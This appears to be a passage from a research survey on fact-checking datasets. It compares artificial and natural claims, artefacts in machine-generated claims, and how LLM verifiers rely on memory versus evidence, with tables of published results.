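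QA-NatVer, one of the systems that Strong and colleagues tested, needed very few artificial claims. It uses Flan-T5, a model already trained to follow instructions. Training it on 64 FEVER claims, annotated by hand with proofs, raised its macro-F1 from 22.2 to 44.7 on Climate-FEVER, from 23.6 to 52.0 on SciFact and from 44.4 to 61.8 on PubHealth. ProoFVer, which uses the older BART, was trained on 145,000 FEVER claims and scored lower on all three. QA-NatVer's gains show that a model can learn something transferable from 64 claims, but the two systems differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that 64 claims are as good as 145,000.

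Training on FEVER first also helps less when the target dataset has more training data. Park and colleagues' BART scored 80.6 percent on Snopes with or without earlier training on FEVER. On SciFact, which has a much smaller training set, training on FEVER first raised the score from 62.0 to 76.7 percent.

Pan and colleagues say that training on FEVER or VitaminC before the 150 target examples improved the results on all five natural test sets. Their table shows an exception on PubHealth, where the 150 examples alone gave 43.6 but training on FEVER-sent first gave 40.9. On both Climate-FEVER variants and on SciFact-para, the gains are large partly because the models trained on 150 examples alone scored about the same as, or worse than, always giving the same answer.

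### Separating the other causes

Evidence, domain, labels, the form of a claim and the origin of its false versions could all affect transfer. The table lists the comparison that comes closest to isolating each of these factors, and does the same for size. Scores are averages over natural test sets unless the row names a dataset.

| Factor | Comparison | Result | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
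| Size | Part of FEVER-sent or all of it | 36.7 → 43.3 | Nothing obvious |
| Evidence length | FEVER-para or FEVER-sent, three verdicts | 24.2 → 43.3 | The text paired with NEI claims |
| Evidence length | FEVER-para or FEVER-sent, two verdicts | 65.5 → 71.6 | Nothing obvious |
| Domain knowledge | BERT or BioBERT, trained on artificial claims | 29.2 → 35.4 | The language model's general knowledge |
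| Label scheme | PubHealth with or without NEI | 21.6 → 58.3 | A constant answer also scores more |
| Form of the claim | Whole tweet or shortened claim, HealthVer model | 45.2 → 62.0 | Some context disappears |
| Origin of false claims | FaVIQ's ordinary or ambiguous questions, tested on Snopes | 63.1 → 66.3 | The second set is an eighth of the size |

The comparison of evidence length is one of the cleanest because the two FEVER variants contain the same claims and verdicts. One uses passages averaging 369 tokens as evidence, and the other uses sentences averaging 36. Switching between them changes the average by 19 points when there are three verdicts, more than the gap between artificial and natural training data, but by only six when there are two. Much of the larger effect therefore seems to involve NEI, perhaps because a model learns different things about insufficient evidence from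 a retrieved sentence than from a whole Wikipedia paragraph.

Domain probably matters too. *Enhancing Health Fact-Checking with LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2025) argues that models trained on general datasets often struggle with medical claims, and that FEVER is a poor fit because it requires no specialist knowledge. Pan and colleagues tested part of this idea by comparing BERT with BioBERT, a version trained further on biological literature, after training both models on FEVER and VitaminC as before. BioBERT's average on natural claims was about six points higher, with most of the gain coming from FEVER-para. SciBERT, which was trained on scientific papers, gave a smaller gain. But RoBERTa-large, a larger model without this specialist training, scored slightly higher than BioBERT (36.1 against 35.4).

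Wührl and Klinger (2022), in *Entity-based Claim Representation Improves Fact-Checking of Medical Content in Tweets*, changed the wording of claims while keeping the evidence fixed, to isolate the effect of the claim's form. They used 264 tweets about COVID-19, 198 supported by the evidence and 66 refuted by it. They tested five versions of MultiVerS, a verifier for scientific claims, that differed in their training data. They ran each model on the whole tweet and then on two shorter versions. One kept only the text from the first medical term to the second, and the other joined the two terms with a label such as "cause of".

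| Training data | F1, whole tweet | F1, best short version |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| FEVER and roughly labelled biomedical data | 8.0 | 32.8 |
| The same, then SciFact | 0.8 | 14.0 |
| The same, then COVID-Fact | 7.9 | 41.3 |
| The same, then HealthVer | 45.2 | 62.0 |

Shortening the claim helped every model, so some of the difficulty of natural claims comes from the text around them. For the HealthVer model, the better short version corrected 74 errors, 66 of which were "not enough information" (NEI) answers, and introduced 28 new ones. One tweet said there was no evidence that COVID-19 vaccines cause infertility, but the short version kept only the words saying that they do.

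Shortening the claims hardly helped the FEVER model, which still scored only 6.5, so their form explains only a small part of its poor performance. The scores are also low compared with the F1 of 75 that always answering "supports" would get. An NEI answer counts as a missed verdict in this measure, and most of the models gave that answer too often. When the HealthVer model did choose a verdict on the short claims, it was right 86 percent of the time.

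The last three models in the table share the same architecture and earlier training. COVID-Fact and HealthVer also cover the same subject as the tweets, so subject alone can't explain why training on HealthVer gave much better results on whole tweets. This is some evidence that naturally worded claims like HealthVer's are better training data than COVID-Fact's headlines and machine-made alterations, although the two datasets also differ in evidence and labels.

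Park and colleagues' FaVIQ experiment is a rare comparison of two kinds of false claim. Training on the part of the dataset based on ambiguous questions gave 66.3 percent accuracy on Snopes, compared with 63.1 percent for the part based on ordinary questions, although the first has only 17,008 training claims and the second has 140,977. On SciFact, the ordinary questions gave the better result, 73.3 percent compared with 68.7 percent. Training on falsehoods based on real confusion may prepare a verifier better for real rumours, while a larger training set may help more with SciFact's negated claims.

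None of these studies changes only whether the claims are artificial or natural. FoolMeTwice and PubHealth are similar in size, but FoolMeTwice uses sentences from Wikipedia as evidence and PubHealth uses journalists' explanations. Climate-FEVER also uses Wikipedia sentences, which gives models trained on FoolMeTwice or FEVER an advantage when they are tested on it.

Transfer between the two datasets with real falsehoods suggests that this shared evidence matters. On PubHealth, a two-verdict model trained on Climate-FEVER-sent scores 55.5, almost as high as the 58.3 of a model trained on FEVER-sent, with about a fiftieth of the examples. But on Climate-FEVER-sent, a model trained on PubHealth scores only 61.8, while one trained on FEVER-sent scores 80.2. Having real claims in both datasets didn't make up for the difference in evidence.

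## What changes when the claims are written by language models?

Language models can write claims about any text in seconds, so claims are no longer scarce, but it is still unclear what a verifier learns from them. Some machine-written claims are artificial in the same sense as FEVER's, because a researcher asked a model for a true or false statement to put in a dataset. Others are sentences from summaries or chatbot answers that a model wrote in ordinary use. No person asserted these sentences, but they resemble natural claims because nobody asked the model for the errors in them.

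The artefacts in SNLI and FEVER came largely from the instruction to write something false. A model can receive the same instruction, so whether its claims contain similar artefacts depends largely on how it produces the false ones.

### Early generators

Pan and colleagues built a claim generator called BART-gen by training BART to produce the claims written by FEVER's annotators from the verdict, the evidence and the names in each claim. They then gave it evidence from another dataset and generated six claims per piece of evidence, using different combinations of verdict and name. BART-gen's refuted claims imitate those of FEVER's annotators, possibly including phrases like "did not". Pan and colleagues report no claim-only test that would show whether it copies such phrases.

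The table compares verifiers trained on FEVER-sent with verifiers trained on BART-gen's claims. The last two columns give the macro-F1 after further training on 150 examples from the target dataset.

| Test set | FEVER-sent | BART-gen | FEVER-sent, then 150 examples | BART-gen, then 150 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate-FEVER-para | 45.0 | 46.5 | 55.1 | 46.9 |
| Climate-FEVER-sent | 48.7 | 51.7 | 51.8 | 52.8 |
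| SciFact-para | 45.0 | 47.8 | 66.1 | 50.1 |
| SciFact-sent | 56.2 | 54.6 | 76.4 | 59.0 |
| PubHealth | 21.6 | 69.8 | 40.9 | 70.5 |

On PubHealth, training on the generated claims worked almost as well as training on the dataset's own data, which gave 72.1. On the other four test sets, the average gain was only about 1.5 points. Pan and colleagues suggest that PubHealth gained so much because its training set has few NEI claims, while BART-gen produced many. But FEVER also has many, so this can't explain the gap between the two verifiers. A likelier reason is that the generated claims let the verifier train on the journalists' explanations that PubHealth uses as evidence.

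Two annotators checked 90 of BART-gen's claims for each of four datasets. About 30 percent didn't match the intended verdict, mostly because BART-gen had confused "refutes" with NEI. Many claims were also trivial, such as one that Gilbert Rothschild was a person. Pan and colleagues think the wrong labels conflicted with the correct ones in the 150 target examples. This would explain why FEVER was the better starting point on three of the five test sets, by 8 to 17 points.

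Wright and colleagues generated true scientific claims from citation sentences in two ways. One program picked a term from the sentence, wrote a question that the term answers, and turned the question and answer into a statement. The other was a BART model trained on the citation sentences that SciFact's annotators had rewritten by hand. They then made false claims by swapping terms in the generated ones.

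KBIN turns true claims into false ones by replacing their terms. It looks up each term in UMLS, a large medical vocabulary, and finds up to 20 closely related terms of the same type. One language model picks the most fluent wording for each replacement, and another picks the version that most strongly contradicts the original. In one claim, "prevents" became "accelerates".

Most of these replacements didn't make the claim false. Annotators compared 100 of KBIN's claims with the originals and found 93 readable. Given the original, 15 of those were definitely false, 75 might have been true, and 3 were definitely true. Under FEVER's strict rules, about five in six of the readable claims would have the wrong label. The method behind COVID-Fact did slightly worse in the same comparison, with 10 definitely false claims out of 83.

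A verifier trained on the generated claims nevertheless scored an F1 of 71 on SciFact, compared with 78 for one trained on SciFact itself. One trained on FEVER scored only 21, but this rose to 68 when Wright and colleagues used SciFact's training data to adjust how readily the model answered NEI. The quality of the true claims hardly affected the score. Annotators accepted 12 percent of the claims from the question-based program and 44 percent of those from BART, but verifiers trained with claims from either source scored 71.

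Wright and colleagues conclude that the generated claims contain fewer artefacts than SciFact's because a claim-only model trained on the generated claims scored close to chance. But they tested this model on SciFact's claims, not on new generated ones. If it had learned to recognise KBIN's replacements, that would not have helped it with negations written by an expert. The result shows that the generated claims don't share SciFact's patterns, but they may have patterns of their own. Wright and colleagues mention the difference between the two sets of claims as a possible cause of the low score.

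### Artefacts in model-written text

A more direct test is to train and test the classifier on text from the same model. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, did this for natural language inference. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral nearly the same instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received, and collected about 134,000 training sentences from each. They then trained BERT to predict the label without the photo caption. It was right 86 to 96 percent of the time on the models' sentences, compared with 72 percent on the crowd workers' and about 33 percent for guessing.

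The models repeated the same words far more than people did. For each writer, the table shows the most frequent word among those that signal a contradiction at least 80 percent of the time. The last column is an estimate that assumes a third of the sentences are contradictions and that no sentence contains the word twice.

| Writer | Word | Occurrences | Share in contradictions | Share of contradictions with the word |
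|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | sleeping | 1,747 | 84% | 3% |
| Llama 2 | celebrity | 2,359 | 92% | 5% |
| GPT-4 | swimming | 16,281 | 92% | 34% |
| Mistral | The (capitalised) | 38,491 | 81% | 70% |

GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, evidently because somebody hiking or cooking can't also be swimming. A simple classifier with only ten words as input labelled over 60 percent of each model's sentences correctly, but it barely beat the baseline on SNLI.

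Gardner and colleagues argue that adding annotators reduces bias only if their habits differ. A dataset written by one model with one prompt is like one written by a single annotator. GPT-4 and crowd workers also share some habits. A classifier trained on the crowd workers' sentences scored 88 percent on GPT-4's sentences, higher than on the crowd workers' own.

Checking the labels wouldn't have revealed the problem. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94 percent of GPT-4's labels in a sample, compared with 93 percent for SNLI. Their results may not fully apply to fact-checking, because they used models from 2023, didn't filter the output, and worked with photo captions, which offer fewer ways to write a falsehood than an encyclopedia or a news report does.

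### Changing the document instead of the claim

A generator can avoid writing false claims altogether by keeping the claim and changing the evidence. Tang, Laban and Durrett did this in *MiniCheck* (2024) to train small verifiers that check whether a document supports a sentence. They used only two verdicts, supported and unsupported, and the second includes claims that the document never mentions. Their first method works as follows:

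1. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into single facts.
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that establish it only in combination. For the fact that a bridge is older than a tower, for example, each sentence could give one of the opening dates.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all of these sentences in its own words. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes more documents, each with one sentence left out. Without the tower's date, the document no longer supports the claim. GPT-4 also checks that the missing fact doesn't follow from the other sentence and the claim's other facts.
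5. The researchers combine the facts into shorter claims and pair these with the documents. A shorter claim that doesn't need the missing sentence is still supported.

The same claim therefore appears with documents that support it and documents that don't, much as in VitaminC, so a verifier can't determine the verdict from the claim's wording alone. The claim's length might still be a clue, because when a sentence is missing from the document, the full claim is always unsupported, while a claim with only one of the facts is often still supported. Longer claims are therefore more likely to be unsupported, unless the researchers balanced the lengths.

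The second method uses real documents because verifiers will have to read them. GPT-4 summarises each third of a document in one sentence, which becomes the claim. The program then removes one sentence of the text at a time and checks which facts in the claim the remaining text still supports. It also compares each claim with the other two thirds of the document, which may support parts of the claim in different words.

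The two methods produced only 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 human-written inference examples that earlier models had misclassified. The best resulting verifier had 770 million parameters. It matched GPT-4 on their benchmark at 1/400 of the cost and beat earlier specialised verifiers by 4 to 10 points.

### What LLM-AggreFact tests

That benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, consists mostly of sentences that models wrote in ordinary use, such as summaries of news and meetings and answers to search queries. Human annotators judged whether a document supports each sentence. Nobody planted errors in the sentences, so artefacts of the kind that come from falsifying on request shouldn't occur. (Tang and colleagues count ten source datasets and later papers count nine. One of them consists of human-written sentences from Wikipedia.)

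The task is easier than checking a rumour in one respect. A claim that the document doesn't mention counts as unsupported, so a verifier never needs the kind of counter-evidence that was missing for the claim about sharks and vaccines.

*What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) examined what kind of reasoning the benchmark requires. Rao and Callison-Burch had GPT-4o-mini explain its verdict on 30,400 examples and sorted the explanations into six types. Direct matching, which means finding a passage that states or paraphrases the claim, was by far the most common. Combining several passages was much rarer overall, although one set of news summaries required it about half the time. Step-by-step checking occurred in at most 0.9 percent of the examples from any source.

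These findings probably make the benchmark look easier than it is. Rao and Callison-Burch kept only the 24,100 examples on which GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human label. The 21 percent they dropped may include many of the hardest cases, along with some labelling errors. They also count 27,988 instances of direct matching, which is more than the number of explanations. Some explanations must therefore be counted more than once, so the share of examples that need only matching is unclear.

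A verifier's explanation also may not show how it reached its verdict. In one example, a small verifier correctly finds that a document giving water's boiling point as 212°F supports the claim that water boils at 100°C, but its explanation includes the false statement that 100°C is equivalent to 100°F.

Rao and Callison-Burch trained this small verifier on GPT-4o-mini's explanations and then classified its mistakes. The most common mistake on LLM-AggreFact was word-overlap bias, in which the verifier accepted a claim because it shared words with the document. This affected 5.3 percent of all examples, and failure to combine information from several sentences affected 4.6 percent. Some of the word-overlap bias may come from the verifier's training rather than the benchmark, because the explanations it learned from mostly match text.

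The companion paper, *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026), gives further evidence that a verifier can score well on LLM-AggreFact largely by matching words between the claim and the document. It reports *balanced accuracy*, the average of a verifier's accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported ones, so a verifier that always gives the same answer scores 50. The paper's small verifier scored 78.1. After further training that rewarded correct answers in the right format, it drifted towards accepting any claim that reused the document's phrases, but its score fell only to 74.2, about a point below GPT-4's 75.3. A claim-only classifier can't detect this shortcut because it doesn't see the document.

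Success on LLM-AggreFact also doesn't carry over to other claims. A later version of MiniCheck with seven billion parameters scored 77.4 there, but 50.0 on SciFact and 51.3 percent on claims that require arithmetic, where guessing would be right half the time. The SciFact comparison needs some caution because, on the same test, Rao and colleagues list 21.7 for a version of their own verifier that gives no explanations. A verifier that had learned nothing should score about 50, so a result that low suggests a problem with the labels or with how they read the model's output.

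### Generated datasets from 2026

Three datasets from 2026 use newer language models to write claims or whole articles. Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues (2026) generated 53,368 claims about 80 databases for *CLAIMDB*. Devasier and colleagues (2026) based their dataset on the OECD's statistical tables. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven models write misleading news articles for *VEX-Bench*. None of the three teams reports training a claim-only classifier.

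| Dataset | How the false claims arise | Nearest thing to an artefact check | Real claims for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimDB | GPT-5 contradicts the answer to a database query | Filters for leaked database terms and for obvious NEI claims | None |
| OECD tables | A rule changes a number, rank, period or direction | Tests of whether a model already knew the figures | None |
| VEX-Bench | A model invents an article or distorts a real one | A count of recurring names | Factual news articles, but no human-written misinformation |

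ClaimDB starts from questions that people had already paired with database queries, such as which Californian cities have the lowest school enrolment. Theologitis and colleagues kept questions whose answers combine many records, ran the queries and gave GPT-5 the results. GPT-5 then wrote some claims that agree with the answer and some that contradict it. Three smaller models from other companies reviewed every claim, and the researchers discarded any claim that at least one model objected to, about 14 percent of the total.

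The NEI claims are probably the easiest to label from their wording alone. GPT-5 wrote three kinds: claims about things the database doesn't cover, claims about what would have happened in other circumstances, and matters of opinion. One claim is that a certain city offers the most "nurturing" learning environment, and another begins with "If Pinecrest had opened a new K-12 campus". A classifier could learn to label such sentences NEI without consulting the database. Theologitis and colleagues noticed that many NEI claims were too obvious, so for two of the three kinds, they drew test claims only from the quarter most similar to the original question and answer. The training set still contains the obvious claims, so a verifier trained on it could learn to recognize NEI claims by their wording.

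In another test, GPT-5-mini judged ClaimDB's test claims without access to the databases. It was right 36.7 percent of the time, close to guessing among three verdicts. This shows that it hadn't memorised the answers, but it doesn't rule out artefacts in the claims, because GPT-5-mini wasn't trained on ClaimDB's labels and so had no chance to learn which wording goes with which verdict.

The OECD claims are less likely to contain stock phrases, because a program decides what each claim will state. It looks for six kinds of fact, such as a country ranking among the top five or a figure that has risen for at least eight years in a row. Qwen3, a language model, then puts the fact into words. To make the claim false, a rule might double the figure, move the country to a very different rank or change an increase to a decrease. The rest of the sentence stays the same, so "did not" should not appear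 more often in false claims. The rules may still create other cues, since a doubled percentage can exceed 100, and if most of the long trends in the tables are increases, "decrease" will appear mainly in false claims.

Devasier and colleagues tested a smaller Qwen3 model's knowledge by hiding the figure in a claim, and the model supplied the exact value 2 percent of the time. When they showed it a whole claim and asked whether it was true, it answered "false" 89 percent of the time and was right in 49 percent of all cases. As with ClaimDB, this is evidence against memorisation but not against patterns that a trained classifier could find.

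The six kinds of fact come from a study of how fact-checked claims are usually phrased, so the generated claims resemble real ones in form. An earlier study by the same group looked for real claims that could be checked against OECD data and found only about 70. The new paper doesn't compare how verifiers perform on the real and generated claims, although even 70 real claims could have been enough to show a large difference.

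The articles in VEX-Bench are closer to the misinformation that fact-checkers might meet. Language models wrote them on 60 topics taken from news coverage between January 2025 and March 2026, either inventing an article or rewriting a factual one so that it misleads. The benchmark rates how much work an article would seem to need from a fact-checker, on five scales such as the density of checkable statements and the apparent authority of the sources, but it doesn't score verifiers on their verdicts.

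The invented articles tend to combine real institutions, such as the US Federal Reserve, with experts who don't exist. Most of the invented names occur only once, but each model reuses a few of them. Huang and colleagues suggest that these names could help identify which model wrote an article. The names would be an artefact for a verifier trained on such articles, much like the politicians' names in TruthSeeker2023.

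The rewritten articles pose a different problem for verifiers that check one claim at a time. A fact-checking program with web search found support for about 96 percent of the claims in the original articles. In the rewritten ones, the share ranged from 25 to 83 percent, depending on how the researchers prompted the models. At the upper end, most of the claims in a misleading article are true, and a verifier has to find the few that aren't. VEX-Bench has no misleading articles written by people on the same topics, so it can't show whether this mixture of true and false claims is typical of machine-written misinformation or of misinformation in general.

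## Does the distinction still matter when the verifier is a large language model?

A large language model can judge claims without any training on fact-checking examples. A user gives it an instruction, or *prompt*, asking whether a claim is true, and it answers from supplied evidence, a web search or its own memory. Because it wasn't trained to match FEVER's claims with their labels, it has had little chance to learn that "did not" usually goes with "refutes". The main worry is instead that it may recall answers from its training text, which covered a large share of the public internet. That text probably included the Wikipedia pages behind FEVER's claims and many of the journalists' articles behind natural claims, and it may have included the datasets themselves.

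Prompting seems to protect against patterns in a particular dataset. On Twitter16, a classifier that saw only dates had a macro-F1 of 95.9, while Thibault and colleagues report an F1 of 55.8 for GPT-4. They consider lower scores like this more realistic.

### GPT-4 with and without search

Thibault and colleagues tested a January 2024 version of GPT-4, once with the claim alone and once with a search tool to gather evidence before answering. The table shows nine of their datasets.

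| Dataset | Kind of claim | F1 without search | F1 with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Artificial | 89.2 | 88.6 |
| FEVEROUS | Artificial | 62.2 | 65.6 |
| HoVer | Artificial | 61.7 | 68.8 |
| FaVIQ | Partly natural | 80.7 | 81.5 |
| COVID-Fact | Partly natural | 67.4 | 67.5 |
| Climate-FEVER | Natural | 65.3 | 66.9 |
| LIAR | Natural | 50.7 | 44.8 |
| LIAR-New | Natural | 63.6 | 69.7 |
| Snopes Fact-news | Natural | 81.4 | 90.6 |

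Search made almost no difference on FEVER, most likely because the claims come from popular Wikipedia pages, so GPT-4 already knew most of the facts. Errors in some of FEVER's examples also left little room for improvement.

Equal scores don't always indicate memory, though. COVID-Fact's two scores are just as close together but more than 20 points lower. Neither memory nor search helps with its many claims that are too vague to judge, or with its doubtful labels. Poor search results could also bring the scores together, because a model that finds nothing useful may answer from memory.

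With search, GPT-4 scored 44 points higher on FEVER than on LIAR, but this gap doesn't measure the difference between artificial and natural claims. GPT-4 also scored 25 points higher on LIAR-New than on LIAR, though both consist of PolitiFact claims. It scored higher on the natural claims from Snopes than on FEVER, and lower on the artificial claims in FEVEROUS than on LIAR-New. LIAR's labels probably explain part of GPT-4's low score on that dataset. If "barely true" statements counted as true here, as they seem to have in the keyword test, GPT-4 was marked wrong for calling them false.

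Two people also read GPT-4's explanations for cases where its verdict differed from the label. They accepted its reasoning in 38 of 100 such cases from FEVER and 55 of 100 from LIAR-New, the natural dataset. GPT-4's explanation for its verdict on FEVER's claim "Vietnam is a place" was that Vietnam is a country. PolitiFact had rated one LIAR-New statement false because of an accompanying fake video that the statement's text doesn't mention. The scores therefore understate how well GPT-4 judged both artificial and natural claims.

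### What a model knows without searching

*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* compares claims from different sources more directly. It reports ROC-AUC, the percent chance that a model rates a randomly chosen false claim as more likely to be false than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 50 and perfect ranking gives 100. The two columns for Llama 3.1 show results for the small 8-billion-parameter model with and without five Google search snippets.

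| Claims | GPT-4.1, no search | Llama 3.1, no search | Llama 3.1, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template: which country a city is in | 99.5 | 98.6 | 98.4 |
| Template: facts about companies | 92.3 | 89.5 | 89.0 |
| Template: CounterFact | 90.8 | 75.4 | 74.3 |
| Model-written, popular Wikipedia subjects | 87.0 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| Model-written, answers to PopQA questions | 84.7 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Model-written, subjects missing from Wikipedia | 81.8 | 73.8 | 71.0 |
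| Natural: AVeriTeC | 76.7 | 62.9 | 74.4 |
| Natural: X-Fact, 25 languages | 62.8 | 51.9 | 73.3 |

Both models did worst on the natural claims, and search helped Llama only on those. The split between natural and artificial claims is less clear for Ministral, another small model in the same paper. Search raised its score on AVeriTeC from 63 to 77 and its scores on all three sets of model-written claims by 6 to 12 points, but made no real difference on the template claims. Search seems to help when a model doesn't already know the answer, which happens more often with natural claims but also with some artificial ones.

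The template claims are also unusually easy. Each states one well-known fact, such as that Zürich is in Switzerland, and researchers have used these sets so often that, according to the paper, models may have trained on them. X-Fact is hard partly because of its languages. When asked for a verdict in words, the small models refused or otherwise failed to give one for as many as 58 percent of non-English claims. AVeriTeC, with 349 claims in English, is therefore the fairest comparison. Even there, some of the gain from search may come from leaked evidence, because a search for a claim from 2020 can easily return the article that fact-checked it.

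*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* hid names and dates to test whether a model was relying on memory. Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, judged 2,554 AVeriTeC claims without evidence, once as written and once with placeholders for people, places and dates. With the placeholders, it came close to calling every claim false, and the share of true claims it recognised fell from 42 to 13 percent. For the claim that Russia had developed a COVID-19 vaccine, the probability it gave to "true" fell from 1.00 to 0.00. Its overall accuracy fell only from 71.0 to 67.8 percent, because 68 percent of the claims are false and a program can score that well by calling them all false.

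Some drop was inevitable, because nobody can judge a claim about an unnamed country. The paper uses the same test on GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in 2017, before nearly all the claims, to estimate how much of the drop came from lost information. Placeholders made GPT-2-XL more likely to answer "true", and the share of true claims it labelled correctly rose from 39 to 69 percent. The paper concludes that most of Qwen3's drop comes from losing access to memorised outcomes.

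GPT-2-XL is a weak control, however. With the names in place it was right 61 percent of the time, less often than a program that always answers "false", so it had hardly any skill to lose. The experiment shows that Qwen3 depends on names to recognise true claims, but not whether it remembered a fact-checker's verdict, a news report or some background about the people involved.

### Claims newer than the training data

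Testing a model on claims that appeared after its training ended should rule out memorised verdicts. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* with 901 English claims that fact-checkers published between October and December 2025. The training data ends in August 2025 for GPT-5.2 and in January 2025 for the two Gemini 3.0 models. The developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5 haven't disclosed cutoff dates, so those models may have trained on some of the claims.

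New claims can still concern old facts, so the researchers tested for this by having each model write a fact-check of each claim from memory. A program split this text and the journalist's article into separate pieces of evidence. The researchers then matched the pieces with the same formula as AVeriTeC's original score, using three measures of similarity. They flagged a claim as potentially contaminated for a model if it passed the threshold on all three.

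Depending on the model, they flagged 17 to 29 percent of the claims. One was that a town in England had cancelled its fireworks so that a walrus could sleep, which happened in 2022. Another was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. Models could reject this because he was born in 2006 and senators must be at least 30. (Strictly speaking, someone too young to serve could still announce a run.)

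Each model then judged the claims as part of DEFAME, a program that lets a language model search the web for text and images. The last two columns cover the 154 claims that counted as clean for all six models on every measure.

| Model | Macro-F1, flagged claims | Macro-F1, other claims | Macro-F1, 154 clean claims | Accuracy, 154 clean claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.7 | 52.8 | 51.7 | 52.0 |
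| GPT-4o-mini | 56.4 | 46.8 | 39.1 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 61.1 | 52.5 | 50.9 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 61.2 | 49.9 | 48.8 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.8 | 52.6 | 55.9 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.5 | 47.2 | 47.0 | 62.3 |

All six models did better on the flagged claims, although the differences for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 could be due to chance. The models may have memorized the answers, or evidence on old, settled facts may be easier for anyone to find. He et al. report that the flagged and unflagged claims are similar in topic and style, but this doesn't make them equally easy to research. "Contaminated" is also a harsh word for a claim that a model can refute using the minimum age for senators, which a human fact-checker would be expected to know.

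The models score low on clean claims. The evidence refutes 105 of the 154, so always answering "refuted" would be 68 percent accurate, more than any of the models achieved. But that strategy would have a macro-F1 of only 27, so the models had learned to separate the verdicts to some extent. With only 19 supported claims, a few different answers could change the models' ranking.

Models do much better on recent news that nobody disputes. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), chatbots answered questions written each day from emerging news and were right 88 percent of the time on average. Gemini 3 Flash was wrong on about one in 22 of these questions but more than one in three of the clean claims, so newness alone can't explain why the claims are hard. One difference between the tasks, among several, is that the answer to a news question has been published before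 anyone writes the question, whereas a new rumour may have no written evidence against it.

A fresh test set can still contain artificial claims. *LiveFact* (2026), a benchmark meant to stay current, uses a language model to write claims from real news reports. This solves the problem of old claims, but the model's writing habits may again give away a claim's label.

### Does the verdict depend on the evidence?

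Prompted models do use evidence on AVeriTeC. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Qwen3-14B was 75.3 percent accurate without evidence, 78.2 percent with evidence dated before the claim and 84.4 percent with all the evidence in the dataset. But most of the improvement came from adding pages that were newer than the claim or that the researchers couldn't date.

For 54 percent of the claims, the researchers found no evidence they could date to before the claim. Using the full set of evidence raised accuracy by 9.0 points on those claims and by 3.1 points on the rest. They treat 3.1 points as the most that hindsight could have added, because some of the undated pages were probably older than the claim. On QuanTemp++, a set of claims about numbers, the full evidence made no difference, since little of it was newer than the claims.

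In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave a model a claim and a document, and asked it for a verdict and the sentences it based the verdict on. They then deleted those sentences and asked again, four times in all. A verifier that relies on evidence should switch to NEI once the relevant sentences are gone. If *a*₀ is its accuracy with the full document and *a*ᵣ its accuracy after *r* deletions, both measured against the original labels, then *a*ᵣ/*a*₀ should fall to zero. The table shows this ratio as a percentage.

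| Model | FEVER, one deletion | FEVER, four deletions | Climate-FEVER, one deletion | Climate-FEVER, four deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45 | 22 | 25 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25 | 2 | 26 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33 | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 32 | 63 | 27 |

The figures after one deletion overstate the role of memory, because a Wikipedia page often repeats a fact and the model may have cited only one of the sentences that state it. The figures after four deletions are a better measure: GPT-4o-mini kept 22 percent of its accuracy on FEVER, but only 1 percent on SciFact and 3 percent on Climate-FEVER and Check-COVID. This would be expected if it remembered facts about famous people and films better than scientific findings. Document length may also matter, since a short scientific abstract soon runs out of sentences to cite.

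Other researchers have tested whether models follow evidence that contradicts what they learned in training, usually with invented contradictions. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) compares two such datasets, CounterFact and ConflictQA, with DRUID, the paper's own dataset of real material. CounterFact fills templates with true or altered facts, and ConflictQA uses claims and evidence largely written by language models. DRUID pairs 1,329 claims from fact-checking sources with 5,490 pieces of text, mostly from automated web searches. Crowd workers judged whether each piece supported or refuted its claim.

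They measured how far evidence moves a model in the right direction. For each possible answer *t* (true, false or none), they compared its probability before the evidence, *p*, with its probability after, *q*:

Δ(t) = (q − p)/(1 − p) if the probability rises, and (q − p)/p if it falls.

The score is the average of Δ(t) over the three answers, with the sign reversed for answers that the evidence should make less likely. It runs from −1 to 1. Suppose that refuting evidence raises the probability of "false" from 0.4 to 0.7 and lowers "true" from 0.4 to 0.2 and "none" from 0.2 to 0.1. Each probability has moved half of the possible distance in the right direction, so the score is 0.5.

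On the artificial datasets, models followed supporting evidence far more than refuting evidence, which often shifted their predictions in the opposite direction to the one it supported. This rarely happened on DRUID, although the models also followed its supporting evidence less closely. Experiments with invented contradictions can therefore overstate how strongly models resist refuting evidence from real web pages. The study tested only two small models, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, so larger models may behave differently.

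Real evidence posed another problem, absent from the artificial datasets, because half of DRUID's retrieved texts took no clear position or were insufficient to judge the claim. Both models also responded more to refuting text when it came from a fact-checking site, possibly because such articles address the claim directly. Leaked evidence is therefore as much a concern for prompted models as it was for BERT on MultiFC.

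Hagström and colleagues describe conflicts between retrieved text and a model's memory as rare, but this depends on whether the text supports or refutes the claim. Without evidence, Llama called the claim false in 58 percent of the cases where DRUID's text supported it, compared with 97 percent for CounterFact.

### Which older findings carry over

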